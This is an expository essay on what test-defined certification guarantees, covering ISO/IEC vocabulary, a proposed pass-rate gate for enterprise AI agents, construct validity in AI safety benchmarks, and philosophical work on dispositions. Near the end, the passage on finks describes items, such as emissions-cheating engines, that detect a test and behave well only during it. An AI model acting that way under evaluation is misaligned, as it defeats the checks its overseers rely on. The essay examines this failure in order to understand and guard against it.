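# Certification defined by passing tests, and what it guarantees

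## What certification is and how a test enters its definition

Certification is a formal statement by a body independent of both maker and buyer that a product, service, person or organisation meets certain requirements. It exists mostly because buyers cannot check for themselves. A shopper cannot measure a toaster's insulation in the shop, and a supermarket cannot watch its suppliers prepare food, so both rely on someone who has checked. Governments also rely on certification. In the United States, makers of radio transmitters need a certificate from a body that the Federal Communications Commission has approved.

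Very often the requirements amount to a test. The rules name a procedure and a score, and any item that reaches the score meets the standard. Such a certificate is *test-defined*. But buyers want to know how the item will behave in use. Certifiers of cars, building products, medicines and software have all faced the problem of how well a pass predicts this, and certifiers of AI systems now face it too.

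### Who does what

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), their joint glossary, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A *specified requirement* is a need or expectation that someone has stated, usually in a standard or a regulation. The *object* is whatever the requirements apply to, such as a material, a design, a claim or a person. *Testing* means determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. Before test results can lead to a certificate, someone has to review them, decide whether they demonstrate that the object fulfils the requirements, and issue a statement to that effect. Issuing the statement is called *attestation*.

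The name of an attestation depends on who issues it. A maker who vouches for its own product issues a *declaration*. *Certification* comes from a third party, which is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product. An outside consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as the maker. Second parties have a user's interest in the product. They include purchasers, consumer groups and even regulators who enforce product law to protect consumers. The glossary has no word for an attestation by a second party.

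According to *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, self-declaration is customary where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the law punishes whoever sells one and has a working way to get it off the market. Certification brings in someone the scheme requires to be impartial, which is why the US government's Energy Star label relies on it. A declaration and a certificate can rest on the same test measurements and differ only in who vouches for the product.

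Several organisations are usually involved in issuing a single certificate. One writes the standard. ISO, for example, writes standards but certifies nobody, so a firm that advertises itself as certified by ISO is wrong. A scheme owner, which may be a government, a trade association or the certifier itself, writes the *scheme*, the rules under which certifiers issue, check and withdraw certificates. A laboratory runs the tests, and it may be the maker's own if the scheme accepts its results. The certifier reviews the results, decides whether to certify and signs the certificate. Afterwards it may carry out *surveillance*, repeating some of the checks at intervals, and it can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object stops meeting the requirements.

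An accreditation body may attest to the certifier's competence and impartiality, though accreditation is not compulsory. Carnahan and Phelps describe accreditation bodies as declaring their own conformity, with some mutual assessment among peers, so the chain of third-party statements ends in a first-party one.

### What a certificate can cover

How much a certificate covers depends on what is certified. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft revision of the guidance on schemes, sorts product schemes into types. In type 1a, usually called *type approval*, the certifier examines one or more samples and issues a certificate for the design. The certifier does not attest to units produced later; the maker declares that they match the approved type. In type 1b, the certifier tests some or all of a single batch, and every item in the batch may then carry the mark. Types 2 to 5 add surveillance,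 with fresh samples from the market, the factory or both, and in types 3 to 5 the certifier also periodically checks how the goods are made. Type 6 is for services and processes.

A certifier can also certify an organisation's management system, meaning the way the organisation runs its affairs. ISO 9001 certificates are of this kind, and the auditor who grants one need not have tested anything the firm sells. Individuals can hold certificates of competence, for instance in food safety. CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, an entry in the Australian science agency's catalogue of responsible-AI practices, lists six things that can be certified for AI: a system, a component, a development process, a developer, an operator or an organisation. The phrase "certified AI" therefore doesn't specify which of these was certified, or to what standard.

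### Property, standard, test, certificate

Carnahan and Phelps point out that a standard meant to make coffee pots electrically safe would miss that aim if it covered only the cord and not the heating element. A pot could pass every test of its cord, carry a genuine certificate, and still shock its owner.

People easily confuse four things here. The *target property* is the quality in use that people want the certificate to assure, in this case safety in the kitchen. The *standard* is a text about cords. The *test* is what a laboratory does to a cord, and the *certificate* is the certifier's statement that the pot meets the standard. The laboratory and the certifier may both have done their work correctly, but the scheme provides no good reason to think that pots with sound cords are safe. The *linking claim* is that items which pass the test have the target property in use, and it is false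 for the coffee pot.

ISO and IEC have no term for the linking claim, but the idea appears in the ISO/IEC draft on schemes. Under the draft, a scheme's designer chooses the requirements at the start so that, "when fulfilled, needs and concerns for assurance are resolved". In the same draft, the certifier's review can cover whether the object fits the scheme's description, whether the requirements are the scheme's own, and whether everyone followed the method. A certifier can do all of this conscientiously for years even if the scheme's linking claim is wrong.

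The first principle of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards, is "separation of types of provisions". The guide covers requirements on the object, methods for a single activity such as a test, and rules for the assessment as a whole in three separate clauses. It has no separate clause for the target property, which appears in a standard only if the drafters write it into the requirements, and they often do not.

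### Three ways to write the standard

Drafters could write a limit on engine emissions in terms of a property, a process or a test. A property rule would require the engine to emit no more than a set amount in use. A process rule would require the maker to develop and build the engine in a certain way. Under a test rule, the engine would conform if it stayed under the limit during a specified laboratory cycle.

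The laboratory cycle may be the same under the first and third wordings, but it has a different role in each. Under the first, the standard is about emissions in use, so the laboratory result is evidence that the engine conforms, but an engine might do well in the laboratory and still breach the standard on the road. Under the third, the standard is about the laboratory cycle itself, so an honestly obtained result establishes whether the engine conforms, because the standard requires nothing else. Under the process wording, the auditor checks records and workshops, and need not consider emissions on the road or in the laboratory.

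The rules that ISO/IEC (2021) set for their drafting committees largely explain why definitions include tests. Committees should, where possible, state requirements in terms of performance rather than design. For a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, whereas a performance requirement lists the stability and strength criteria that the table must meet under given conditions. Carnahan and Phelps make the same point with a water pipe, for which a standard could require copper of a certain gauge or require that a sample withstand a certain pressure. The performance requirement leaves makers free to invent a better pipe. ISO/IEC also generally prefers tests on the finished product to requirements on manufacturing, with exceptions such as pressure vessels, whose manufacture may need to be inspected.

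The rules also limit committees to requirements that someone can objectively verify, which excludes phrases like "sufficiently strong". Committees may not include a requirement on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time.

Suppose a committee wants tables to survive twenty years of family use. It can't simply require that they be "strong", or that they last twenty years unless there is a quick test for that, so it specifies a load and a number of repetitions. A conforming table is then defined as one that bears that load that many times. This is sensible because two laboratories will agree on the result and the maker knows what to aim for. But the standard no longer mentions twenty years. The expectation that a conforming table will last that long rests on a separate claim linking the test to durability. The committee may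 have had excellent grounds for that claim, but the buyer never sees them.

Not every scheme defines certification by passing specific tests. The ISO/IEC draft allows general requirements such as "safe to use" or "fit for intended purpose", and the glossary allows inspectors to use professional judgement to decide whether such requirements are met. The certifier is then claiming more, has a harder job and can more easily be wrong.

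### Two senses of "guarantee"

When people say that a certificate guarantees safety, they may mean either that it gives good grounds for believing the item is safe, or that it comes with a promise of payment, repair or replacement if the item proves unsafe.

ISO and IEC do not treat certification as a guarantee. In a note to their definition of attestation, they state that the assurance it conveys does not, "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". Their drafting rules exclude guarantee terms from standards as commercial matters, and do not allow a manufacturer's guarantee to replace a lifetime requirement that nobody can test.

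Either kind of guarantee can exist without the other. A laboratory may have strong evidence that a ladder will hold and promise the climber nothing. A shop may replace every kettle that fails because its prices cover the replacements, even if it can't predict which kettles will fail. The seal of the American magazine Good Housekeeping carries both kinds. Its institute evaluates the product, and if the product proves defective within two years of its sale, the magazine promises a repair, a replacement, or a refund of the purchase price up to $2,000. The promise is some evidence of quality, since a magazine that kept having to pay would presumably become more selective. But it is weak evidence that a product won't cause losses greater than its price, such as a kitchen fire started by a defective cooker, because the promise covers at most the cooker.

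### An AI agent that passes 95% of its scenarios

Certification needs a standard to certify against, and AI standards have been slow to arrive. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification is consistently among the last parts of governance to mature. CDEI, a UK government unit, based the report on interviews with experts in fields from aerospace to bioethics. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) consider programs built on large language models that carry out tasks in a company's systems with some independence. They observe that regulated industries have nothing like aviation's software standard for these agents yet, and instead of waiting for one, they propose a scheme with its own standard, test and certificate.

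At a Vietnamese bank, an agent that screened new customers for money-laundering risk handled 27 cases correctly in a shadow run but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A faulty setting had stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Under Vietnamese law, the bank, not the vendor, is liable for such a miss.

Tuan and Sanyal's scheme starts with an "operational envelope", a formal statement of what the agent may do, in which domains, under which safety rules and regulations, and with how much autonomy. An anti-money-laundering agent, for example, may flag a suspicious transaction and file a report, but it may not approve a loan and must never disclose the report to the person concerned. Software then generates test scenarios from an *ontology*, a structured description of the industry's concepts and regulations. Each regulation yields at least two scenarios, one in which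 the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. A numerical limit, such as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, adds cases just above and just below it. Other scenarios test business calculations or check whether the agent can be tricked into breaking its rules. A language model marks each response as a pass or a fail.

The share of passes fixes the verdict, and the verdict controls a gate between the agent and live use:

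| Share of scenarios passed | Verdict | Effect at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | Approved | The agent may go into production |
| 0.80 to below 0.95 | Conditional | An authorised human must review and approve it first |
| Below 0.80 | Rejected | The gate blocks the agent |

The resulting "Trust Certificate" contains the envelope, the scenarios, the result of each, the verdict, the time, and a cryptographic signature that ties them to one version of the agent. Any change to the agent's code, the underlying model or the ontology voids the certificate. Tuan and Sanyal also want the scenarios to cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements, a separate condition from the pass rate. In their pilot, the ontology-based scenario sets covered an average of 48.3% of a 125-requirement checklist.

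The gate is still a proposal, and its designers call the two thresholds "illustrative engineering parameters" that they have not yet calibrated against incident rates in real deployments. No agent in the pilot reached 0.95. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. The definition of the certificate doesn't specify an issuing body, so its classification in the ISO/IEC vocabulary depends on who runs the simulation. It is a declaration if the agent's vendor does, a certification if an independent body does, and a second-party attestation, which has no special name, if the bank tests an agent it has bought.

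The rules are unusually explicit, however, so the parts are easy to tell apart. Tuan and Sanyal present the certificate as an attestation of "agent safety". The target property is that the agent will stay within acceptable bounds across the situations it may meet. The standard for "Approved" is a pass rate of 0.95, and the test is a set of simulated scenarios judged by a language model. The linking claim would be that agents which reach 0.95 in the simulation also stay within those bounds in deployment. How well the pass rate alone supports that claim is partly a statistical question.

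Suppose a bank's agent scores 0.96. Under the rules it is Approved, and it starts serving real customers. What has the bank learned about how the agent will behave with them?

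## What follows from the definition alone

The bank can conclude from the verdict alone that its agent passed at least 95% of the simulated scenarios. Anyone who knows the rules could say the same of every Approved agent without seeing it, because that is what "Approved" means. No wording of the definition could establish whether the agent will catch next month's sanctions matches.

### The argument in five steps

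Call the test T and the target property P.

1. "Certified" means "passed T".
2. So every certified item passed T, whatever the world is like.
3. Buyers care about P, a property of the item in use.
4. No definition of "certified" makes it true that items which pass T have P.
5. So the definition gives no assurance of P, and the linking claim needs support of its own.

Step 2 is true in the way that "every bachelor is unmarried" is true. It would hold if T were an excellent test, and it would hold if T were a coin toss. It also leaves open whether a particular item really is certified, since a laboratory can misreport a result and a seller can forge a mark. (Some standards admit any item that *would* pass T, which changes what the certifier has to establish.)

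The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Two countries could adopt the coffee-pot standard that covered only the cord. In one, every maker happens to fit sound heating elements, so the certified pots are safe. In the other, some makers fit bad ones, and some certified pots give people shocks. The standard is the same in both countries, so the first country's pots must be safe because of their heating elements, not because of the standard's definition of a conforming pot.

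A committee might try to guarantee P by writing it into the definition, so that "certified" means "passed T and is safe in use". Every certified pot would then be safe by definition, but a laboratory that had only run T would no longer know which pots were certified. Knowing that certified pots are safe would not help a buyer who could not be sure from the label that the pot in the shop was certified.

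For some tests, a mathematical proof shows that anything that passes must have P. The proof supports the linking claim regardless of what "certified" means.

The conclusion is modest. A pass may be very good evidence of P. The argument is only about where the evidence comes from.

### Is safety just what the safety test measures?

Premise 4 assumes that having P is different from passing T. *Operationalism* denies this, because it holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Its best-known advocate was Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), all the known pressure gauges broke down at such extremes, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927),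 Bridgman applied his answer to all concepts: "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". The psychologist Edwin Boring had already written in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test".

A certifier could likewise define "safe" as "passes T". Whatever passes T would then be safe, premise 4 would be false, and nobody could object that T was the wrong test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Donald Gillies, explains that the most extreme operationalism makes every measurement method automatically valid, by convention or tautology.

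But Bridgman's own rules count against the certifier. He held that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. Testing a cord in a laboratory is one operation and counting shocks in kitchens is another, so "laboratory safety" and "kitchen safety" are two concepts, and the buyer was asking about the kitchen. Bridgman also held that a concept has no meaning outside the range of actual experiment. He accepted that people will talk about untested regions anyway, but said that they are then extrapolating and that the justification lies "in the experiment of the future". A bank that relies on a certificate is extrapolating from simulated customers to real ones. The accents on people's names looked like a trivial detail at the Vietnamese bank, but Bridgman would not let even a physicist dismiss such a detail until experiment had shown that it made no difference.

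Boring's definition is no more help, because he offered it only as a narrow starting point until further observation extended it. He wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, since the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader. He had seen people misled by a familiar term. When US army psychologists found that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, people exclaimed that they were a nation of fourteen-year-olds. Yet the figure described only performance on the tests, and adults presumably go on gaining skill and knowledge all their lives. The army also had competent surgeons who scored low but whose value nobody doubted, and it would have lost them if it had chosen surgeons by test score. A scheme that calls a pass rate "safety" invites the same mistake, because readers will assume the ordinary meaning.

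### Construct validity

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Two of the committee's contributors, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), set out its main new idea, *construct validity*, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures a *construct*, an attribute that psychologists postulate and expect test performance to reflect, such as anxiety proneness.

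Cronbach and Meehl argue that operational definitions are a problem because researchers usually mean more by a term than the measurement that defines it. For example, an experimenter may measure an animal's hunger by the hours since it last ate. But if the experimenter thinks of hunger as a need in the animal's tissues, this measure is a poor equivalent because it ignores how much energy the animal has used.

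They work through an imaginary case. Scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs just that figure and the conditions of the study. But once a psychologist says that X measures anxiety proneness, other interpretations become possible, such as that X measures academic ambition. To choose between these two, the psychologist needs results that they predict differently. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of each student's tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. That pattern fits anxiety and is hard to explain by ambition.

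A linking claim can have either kind of support. If the bank only wants to predict how many sanctions matches its agent will miss in its present work, it can compare pass rates with later misses. If it wants to call the agent safe, its claim also covers situations nobody has recorded, so it needs some account of why agents that pass would behave well there, supported by several lines of evidence. The same pass may support the prediction but not the claim of safety. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," and for a certificate that principle is the linking claim.

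They placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the test. Until the evidence is available, they thought, its users have "no justification for employing the test as a basis for terminal decisions". Admitting an agent to production through the 0.95 gate would be such a decision, and that threshold is still uncalibrated.

### What an operationalist can still say

A careful operationalist has a better answer than "safety is what T measures", which is to ask what the critic means by the "safety in use" that the test is compared with. People find out about safety in use by counting fires, reading incident reports or running a longer trial. These are also operations with faults of their own, so the critic is only comparing one test with another.

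Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychologist who looks for "compulsive rigidity" by noting whether patients count the dots in a drawing, and who checks the results against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient counted no dots, but the psychiatrist rated him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter may be no better a sign of rigidity than counting dots. Similarly, incident reports may be a poor guide to safety if staff don't notice or report incidents. Anyone who says that a test misses "real safety" should be able to say what they would expect to observe if they were right.

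The five-step argument still holds, however, because it doesn't depend on a perfect view of P. Even if P is as plain as "misses no more than one sanctions match in a year of live use", no definition of "certified" limits the number of misses.

People can also discover that a test misleads them without first having a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter whose kilns were too hot for a mercury thermometer. He defined a new scale by how much a piece of clay shrank in the heat. The scale was sound as a measure of shrinkage, but when he converted it to Fahrenheit, his air-furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell disputed these figures partly with evidence that required no thermometer. Chemists who used silver crucibles knew from experience that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, yet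 Wedgwood's numbers put its melting point at four and a half times red heat.

Present-day defenders of operationalism mostly accept the need for such checks. Uljana Feest, a philosopher of psychology, told Sutton (2025), in *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*, that even the early operationists in psychology used their definitions as tools for finding out more, and that most of them never believed a measurement captured the whole of a concept. *Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics* summarises Vessonen's version of operationalism, in which researchers may define a quantity by a test if they check that the test captures what people commonly mean by the word and yields usable scores. A certification scheme that adopted this rule would have to give its buyers the same evidence that Cronbach and Meehl asked for.

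### Construct validity in AI safety benchmarks

AI developers and researchers measure safety largely with benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. An AI certificate defined by passing tests would probably use them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the counts as trends.

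| What the benchmark does | Share of the 210 |
|---|---|
| Grounds its definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard | 38% |
| Relies on isolated exchanges of a single turn | 68% |
| Uses a pass/fail proportion as its main or only measure | 79% |
| Covers only known risks, specified in advance | 81% |

Yu and colleagues describe the typical benchmark as a "proxy of a proxy". Its designers first turn an abstract idea, such as harmfulness, into a set of prompts, and then turn the model's responses into a number. Either step can lose something important. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has established how the score relates to harm. The 38% figure doesn't show that the remaining benchmarks measure the wrong thing, and some may measure safety quite well, but their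 designers have given users little reason to think so. Even citing a framework provides much weaker evidence than comparing scores with what happens in use, which few designers have tried.

One calculation in the review shows how much the missing link can matter. An older model, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those asking for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, about 0.05% of queries were about self-harm and 5.9% asked for sexual content. For each category, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of benchmark prompts that the model didn't refuse by the share of real queries in that category. By that formula, a self-harm query gets past refusal about once in 90,000 queries, and one for sexual content about once in 110. (Their table prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) Both refusal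 rates look high, but the exposures differ by a factor of about 800. The formula still assumes that the model treats real users' requests as it treated the benchmark's prompts, which is itself a linking claim.

Some of the gap would remain even with better prompts, because the harm an output does depends on more than the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) calls tests of a model's capabilities "critical, but insufficient" for this reason. A test can show that a model is likely to produce false statements, but whether they deceive anyone depends on who reads them and whether the application makes clear that a machine wrote them.

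### When the test result is nearly all the buyer wants

Premise 3 looks weaker for some goods. An employer who needs letters typed and asks applicants to type one cares about the performance itself, unlike an employer who gives them a puzzle with blocks. Cronbach and Meehl call tests like the typing test work samples and remark that the behaviour tested "may be an end in itself".

The octane rating of petrol comes close to this. It measures how well a fuel resists knocking, or igniting at the wrong moment, in a standard test engine. Most drivers want only the number given in the car's manual, and the engineers designed the car with that number in mind. A limit on gluten in parts per million also comes close, but for a different reason. The analyst measures the same substance that makes people with coeliac disease ill.

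Labels like these seldom mislead people, because their linking claims are short and well supported. For petrol, engineers made the claim true by building cars to suit the test, though a worn or overheated engine may knock on fuel that suited it when new. A gluten limit is a concentration, so ten slices of bread contain ten times as much gluten as one, and medical research is needed to determine how much a patient can tolerate. The patient also eats different bread from the sample the laboratory analysed.

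Premise 3 fails outright only for someone who wants the certificate itself, such as a supplier bidding for a contract that requires one. The definition gives that supplier everything it wants from certification, but whoever wrote the requirement presumably wanted P.

### The standard metre

A stipulation sometimes appears to yield more than a truth about words. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people can use a sample to fix what a term refers to, and so come to know a fact about the sample without measuring it. In his example, which Salmon (1988) quotes at length in *How to Measure the Standard Metre*, someone stipulates that "one metre" is to name the length that a certain stick has at a certain moment. The phrase then names that length even when we talk about how things might have been. Had the stick been hotter at that moment, it would have been longer than one metre. So "the stick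 is one metre long" is *contingent*, meaning that it is true but could have been false. Yet whoever made the stipulation seems to know it at once, without measuring the stick.

A certification scheme could use the same method. Its owner picks a table that has passed the test and uses "Grade A" to name the durability that table had on that day. "This table has Grade A durability" is then a contingent fact about wood and glue, and the owner seems to know it without investigation. This knowledge seems more substantive than anything step 2 could provide.

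Whatever the owner knows in this way doesn't help the buyer, though, because it is about the sample, and someone still has to compare every other table with the sample. The owner could also have made the same stipulation about a table that was going to collapse within the week. Salmon makes a parallel point against Kripke. A person who had heard of the stick but never seen it could introduce the word "metre" in the same way, while being wildly wrong about how long the stick was. That person knows at most that "one metre" is their name for the stick's length, whatever it is. To know of that particular length that the stick has it, they must see the stick or hear about it from someone who has seen it.

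According to Salmon, Kripke later conceded, in lectures in 1986, that the metre stick was not a "pure case" of fixing a reference by description. The rest of that dispute doesn't matter to the buyer. Even if Kripke was right, the scheme's owner knows only that the sample has Grade A durability, and still has to find out whether Grade A is enough for twenty years of family use.

### A stipulated class can still be a useful one

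The certifier can also reply that the metre is extremely useful even though its length was chosen, so a class of products defined by stipulation could be just as useful.

After defining intelligence by the tests, Boring reported that people who did well on one test tended to do well on another, and that children roughly kept their rank within a group as they grew. He learned this by testing people and could not have got it from the definition. Other definitions were available, and some proved fruitless. Cronbach and Meehl recount that psychologists tried reaction time as a measure of ability before they took up Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. A limit on reaction time sorts people just as sharply as a score on Binet's scale does. Psychologists kept Binet's scale because children's scores on it tended to agree with their teachers' judgments, and they dropped reaction time.

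So anyone who gives this reply grants step 5. If certified tables break less often than others, people know it from records of broken tables or from understanding how tables fail, not from the definition, which would be the same if certified tables broke just as often.

The definition lets people agree on which tables are certified. A researcher can then count breakages among certified and uncertified tables, which makes the linking claim much easier to check. Until someone has checked that claim, or has another good reason to believe it, a buyer who knows which tables passed still doesn't know whether they will last.

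## Has passed, would pass, will behave well: three wordings of a standard

The owners of a table scheme might try to give that buyer more by changing the tense of their standard. They could keep the same load test and say that a table conforms if:

- it *has passed* the test;
- it *would pass* the test if someone ran it at any time in the next twenty years; or
- it *will behave well* whenever a family uses it.

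A laboratory can determine in an afternoon whether a table has passed its tests, and nothing that happens to the table afterwards can change that fact. If the table then spends a month in a flooded warehouse, it has still passed. This suits the certifier, but it means the certificate remains true even if the table has rotted. Expiry dates and surveillance are meant to compensate for this.

Under the "will behave well" wording, conforming tables hold up by definition, but nobody could identify them in the shop. The same problem applies to the coffee pots that a committee had defined as safe in use. If a table collapses in year twelve, it never conformed, and the certifier was wrong at the time. The wording also lets a rotten table in a locked attic conform, because a table that nobody uses never fails. The owners presumably mean that a table *would* behave well if a family used it.

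The owners can check a past-tense standard on the day, but it doesn't guarantee that a table will behave well later. A future-tense standard guarantees good behaviour by definition, but nobody can know on the day which tables meet it. "Would pass" seems to avoid both problems, because it describes what the table is like now and also covers tests that nobody has run. American standards for both medicines and cars use this wording.

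### Medicines that nobody has tested

The US Pharmacopeia (USP) publishes quality standards for medicines. Each medicine has a *monograph*, which lists tests and the results that an acceptable sample must give, and a set of General Notices applies to all the monographs. In an older edition, reproduced in USP's *Conformance to Standards*, the standards apply "at any time in the life of the article from production to expiration", and any article tested as directed "shall comply". Read strictly, "shall comply" covers only articles that someone tests. The later wording, in USP's *Applicability of Standards*, also covers untested articles. Every official article is "expected to meet the compendial standards if tested" (the compendium is USP's book of standards), and an article that someone does test must meet them. The standard therefore applies to an unopened bottle too, although "expected" is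 weaker than "must".

The "would pass" wording has a practical reason. To measure how much of a drug a tablet contains, an analyst typically dissolves it. If the standard required each tablet to have passed that test, no tablet that met the standard would be left for a patient to take.

USP leaves makers, buyers and regulators to decide how often to test. Confidence in the untested tablets has to come largely from how the maker produces them. USP mentions specifications approved by the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rules on good manufacturing practice, which it says "can help ensure" that an article complies and goes on complying. The promise also depends on age, packaging and storage. According to USP's *Preservation, Packaging, Storage, and Labeling*, the expiry date marks the period in which the article may be expected to meet its monograph, and it applies to a particular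 formulation in a particular package. The maker's precautions are meant to work until then "when stored as directed", so a tablet left in a hot car may no longer pass.

A tablet that would pass its monograph's tests at any time before its expiry date has the right ingredient in the right amount, as far as those tests can determine. The evidence for the linking claim, that this amount helps patients, comes from clinical trials.

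### Cars that their makers certify

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has more than 60 vehicle safety standards in force, which combine performance requirements with test procedures. One standard, for example, limits how far a crash-test dummy's chest may be compressed in a crash at up to 35 mph. Carmakers certify their own cars without advance approval from NHTSA, so the certificate is a declaration in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. NHTSA later buys and tests some of the certified cars, under a programme it has run since 1968.

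The maker need not have run the official test, or any test. NHTSA (2020) explains in a notice on its test procedures that the maker can rely on simulations or engineering analyses if it took reasonable care in certifying that the car would meet the standard when NHTSA tested it. But in a letter to a company, NHTSA called testing by the official procedure "the soundest way" to assure compliance. The agency observed in 1971 that careful makers normally leave a margin by running their own tests under conditions a little harsher than the standard specifies.

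The requirement also covers far more tests than anyone could carry out. The regulation that defines "any", reproduced in FindLaw's *Explanation of usage*, gives the example of a vehicle that must meet a requirement when tested at any point between 18 and 22 inches above the ground. NHTSA may strike the vehicle only once, but the vehicle must be able to pass at every point in that range.

In law, whether a car would pass is a separate question from whether its maker had good grounds for saying it would. A maker that took reasonable care may escape civil penalties if its car fails, but it must still stop selling the car, tell the owners and repair the fault free of charge.

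The wording is harder to interpret when the test cannot be run. To check electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, NHTSA uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a precise pattern, but some driverless cars have no steering wheel. In 2016 the agency told Google that a maker could not certify such a car unless NHTSA had a way to verify that it complied. The 2020 notice withdrew that view. A maker may now certify the car if it has good evidence that the stability control performs as required, such as results from a simulation or from a test that controls the car without a steering wheel. A maker still needs an exemption to leave out a part that a standard explicitly requires, such as the foot control in the brake standard.

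Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, announced in July 2022 that it had certified a vehicle without traditional driving controls. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency examined the basis for that certificate, inspected two vehicles and found several apparent breaches of the standards. In August 2025 it granted Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company cover up or remove its statements that the vehicles complied. *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides* (Popa, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 Zoox also had permission to carry paying passengers in robotaxis without steering wheels. This exemption, the first of its kind in the United States, covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. An exemption lets a company operate a car without meeting a standard, so it doesn't show that the car would pass.

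For a car without a steering wheel, "would pass if tested" has to mean something like "has what makes other cars pass", because the car couldn't get through the official procedure unaltered. Philosophers have reached a similar idea by asking what makes it true that an untouched glass would break if struck.

### The wire that goes live when touched

A *disposition* is a property that consists in how a thing would behave under given conditions. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. The obvious account of this is the *simple conditional analysis*, which the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed:

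> A thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s.

If this is right, "would pass if tested" describes a property that an item has even between tests, and a pass only reveals it.

In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the simple analysis, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). A wire is "live" if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a dead wire is attached to an *electro-fink*, a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live just in time. Current would flow if a conductor touched this wire, so by the simple analysis the wire is live, even though it is dead while no conductor is about to touch it.

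Suppose a wire is live only while someone is testing or using it. An electrician who certifies wires as live by touching them would certify this one, because the touch itself makes it live. The wire therefore meets a "would pass if tested at any time" standard, even though it is dead whenever nobody is testing or using it.

The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever something touches it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that such a device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker. The wire is live until someone grasps it, and then the breaker cuts the current before it can kill them.

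Neither device should worry a buyer, because each responds to any touch, the buyer's as well as the electrician's, so the wire behaves in use as it did in the test. But if a device made a dead wire live only when the electrician's probe touched it, the wire would pass whenever it was tested and never light the buyer's lamp. Some car makers have sold engines that similarly detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. A fink therefore makes a certificate unreliable when its trigger is present in the test but absent in use.

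### Lewis's repair

David Lewis, a philosopher at Princeton, accepted Martin's refutation and proposed a better analysis. He first had to meet two objections to the counterexample.

One objection concerned timing. If the device takes a moment to cut the current, some current flows first, and the simple analysis seems to give the right answer. If the device takes no time, the example is too far-fetched to trust. Lewis replied that many responses take time to complete. Electrocution requires a certain current for a certain period, so a device that works quickly but not instantly can cut the current before electrocution is complete.

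The other objection was that the device changes what the wire is disposed to do, so the wire with the electro-fink attached is live. Lewis answered by imagining a sorcerer who is fond of one glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but is resolved to cast a spell that toughens it the moment anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, yet it is an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line, which are fragile. Lewis thought it clear that duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so the sorcerer's glass is fragile too, and its protection comes from the sorcerer.

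His repaired analysis therefore looks for a cause inside the thing. With the details slightly simplified, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if:

1. x has some intrinsic property B at t, meaning a property that doesn't depend on x's surroundings; and
2. if x underwent s at t and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause r, with B supplying everything that x itself contributes to the cause.

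The dead wire now counts as dead. While nobody touches it, it has no property that would combine with a touch to produce a current, since the device supplies that property only later. The live wire attached to the reverse device counts as live, because it would conduct if it kept the property it has now.

Under this reading of "would pass", a certifier couldn't rely on the touch alone. The electrician would also need to know that the wire was live beforehand, perhaps by tracing it back to its supply. The sorcerer's glass similarly shows that a pass can be due to someone other than the thing tested. Lewis also describes Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. The dangerous disposition is the brother's, so a certificate for Willie alone would mislead anyone who met him while his brother was away.

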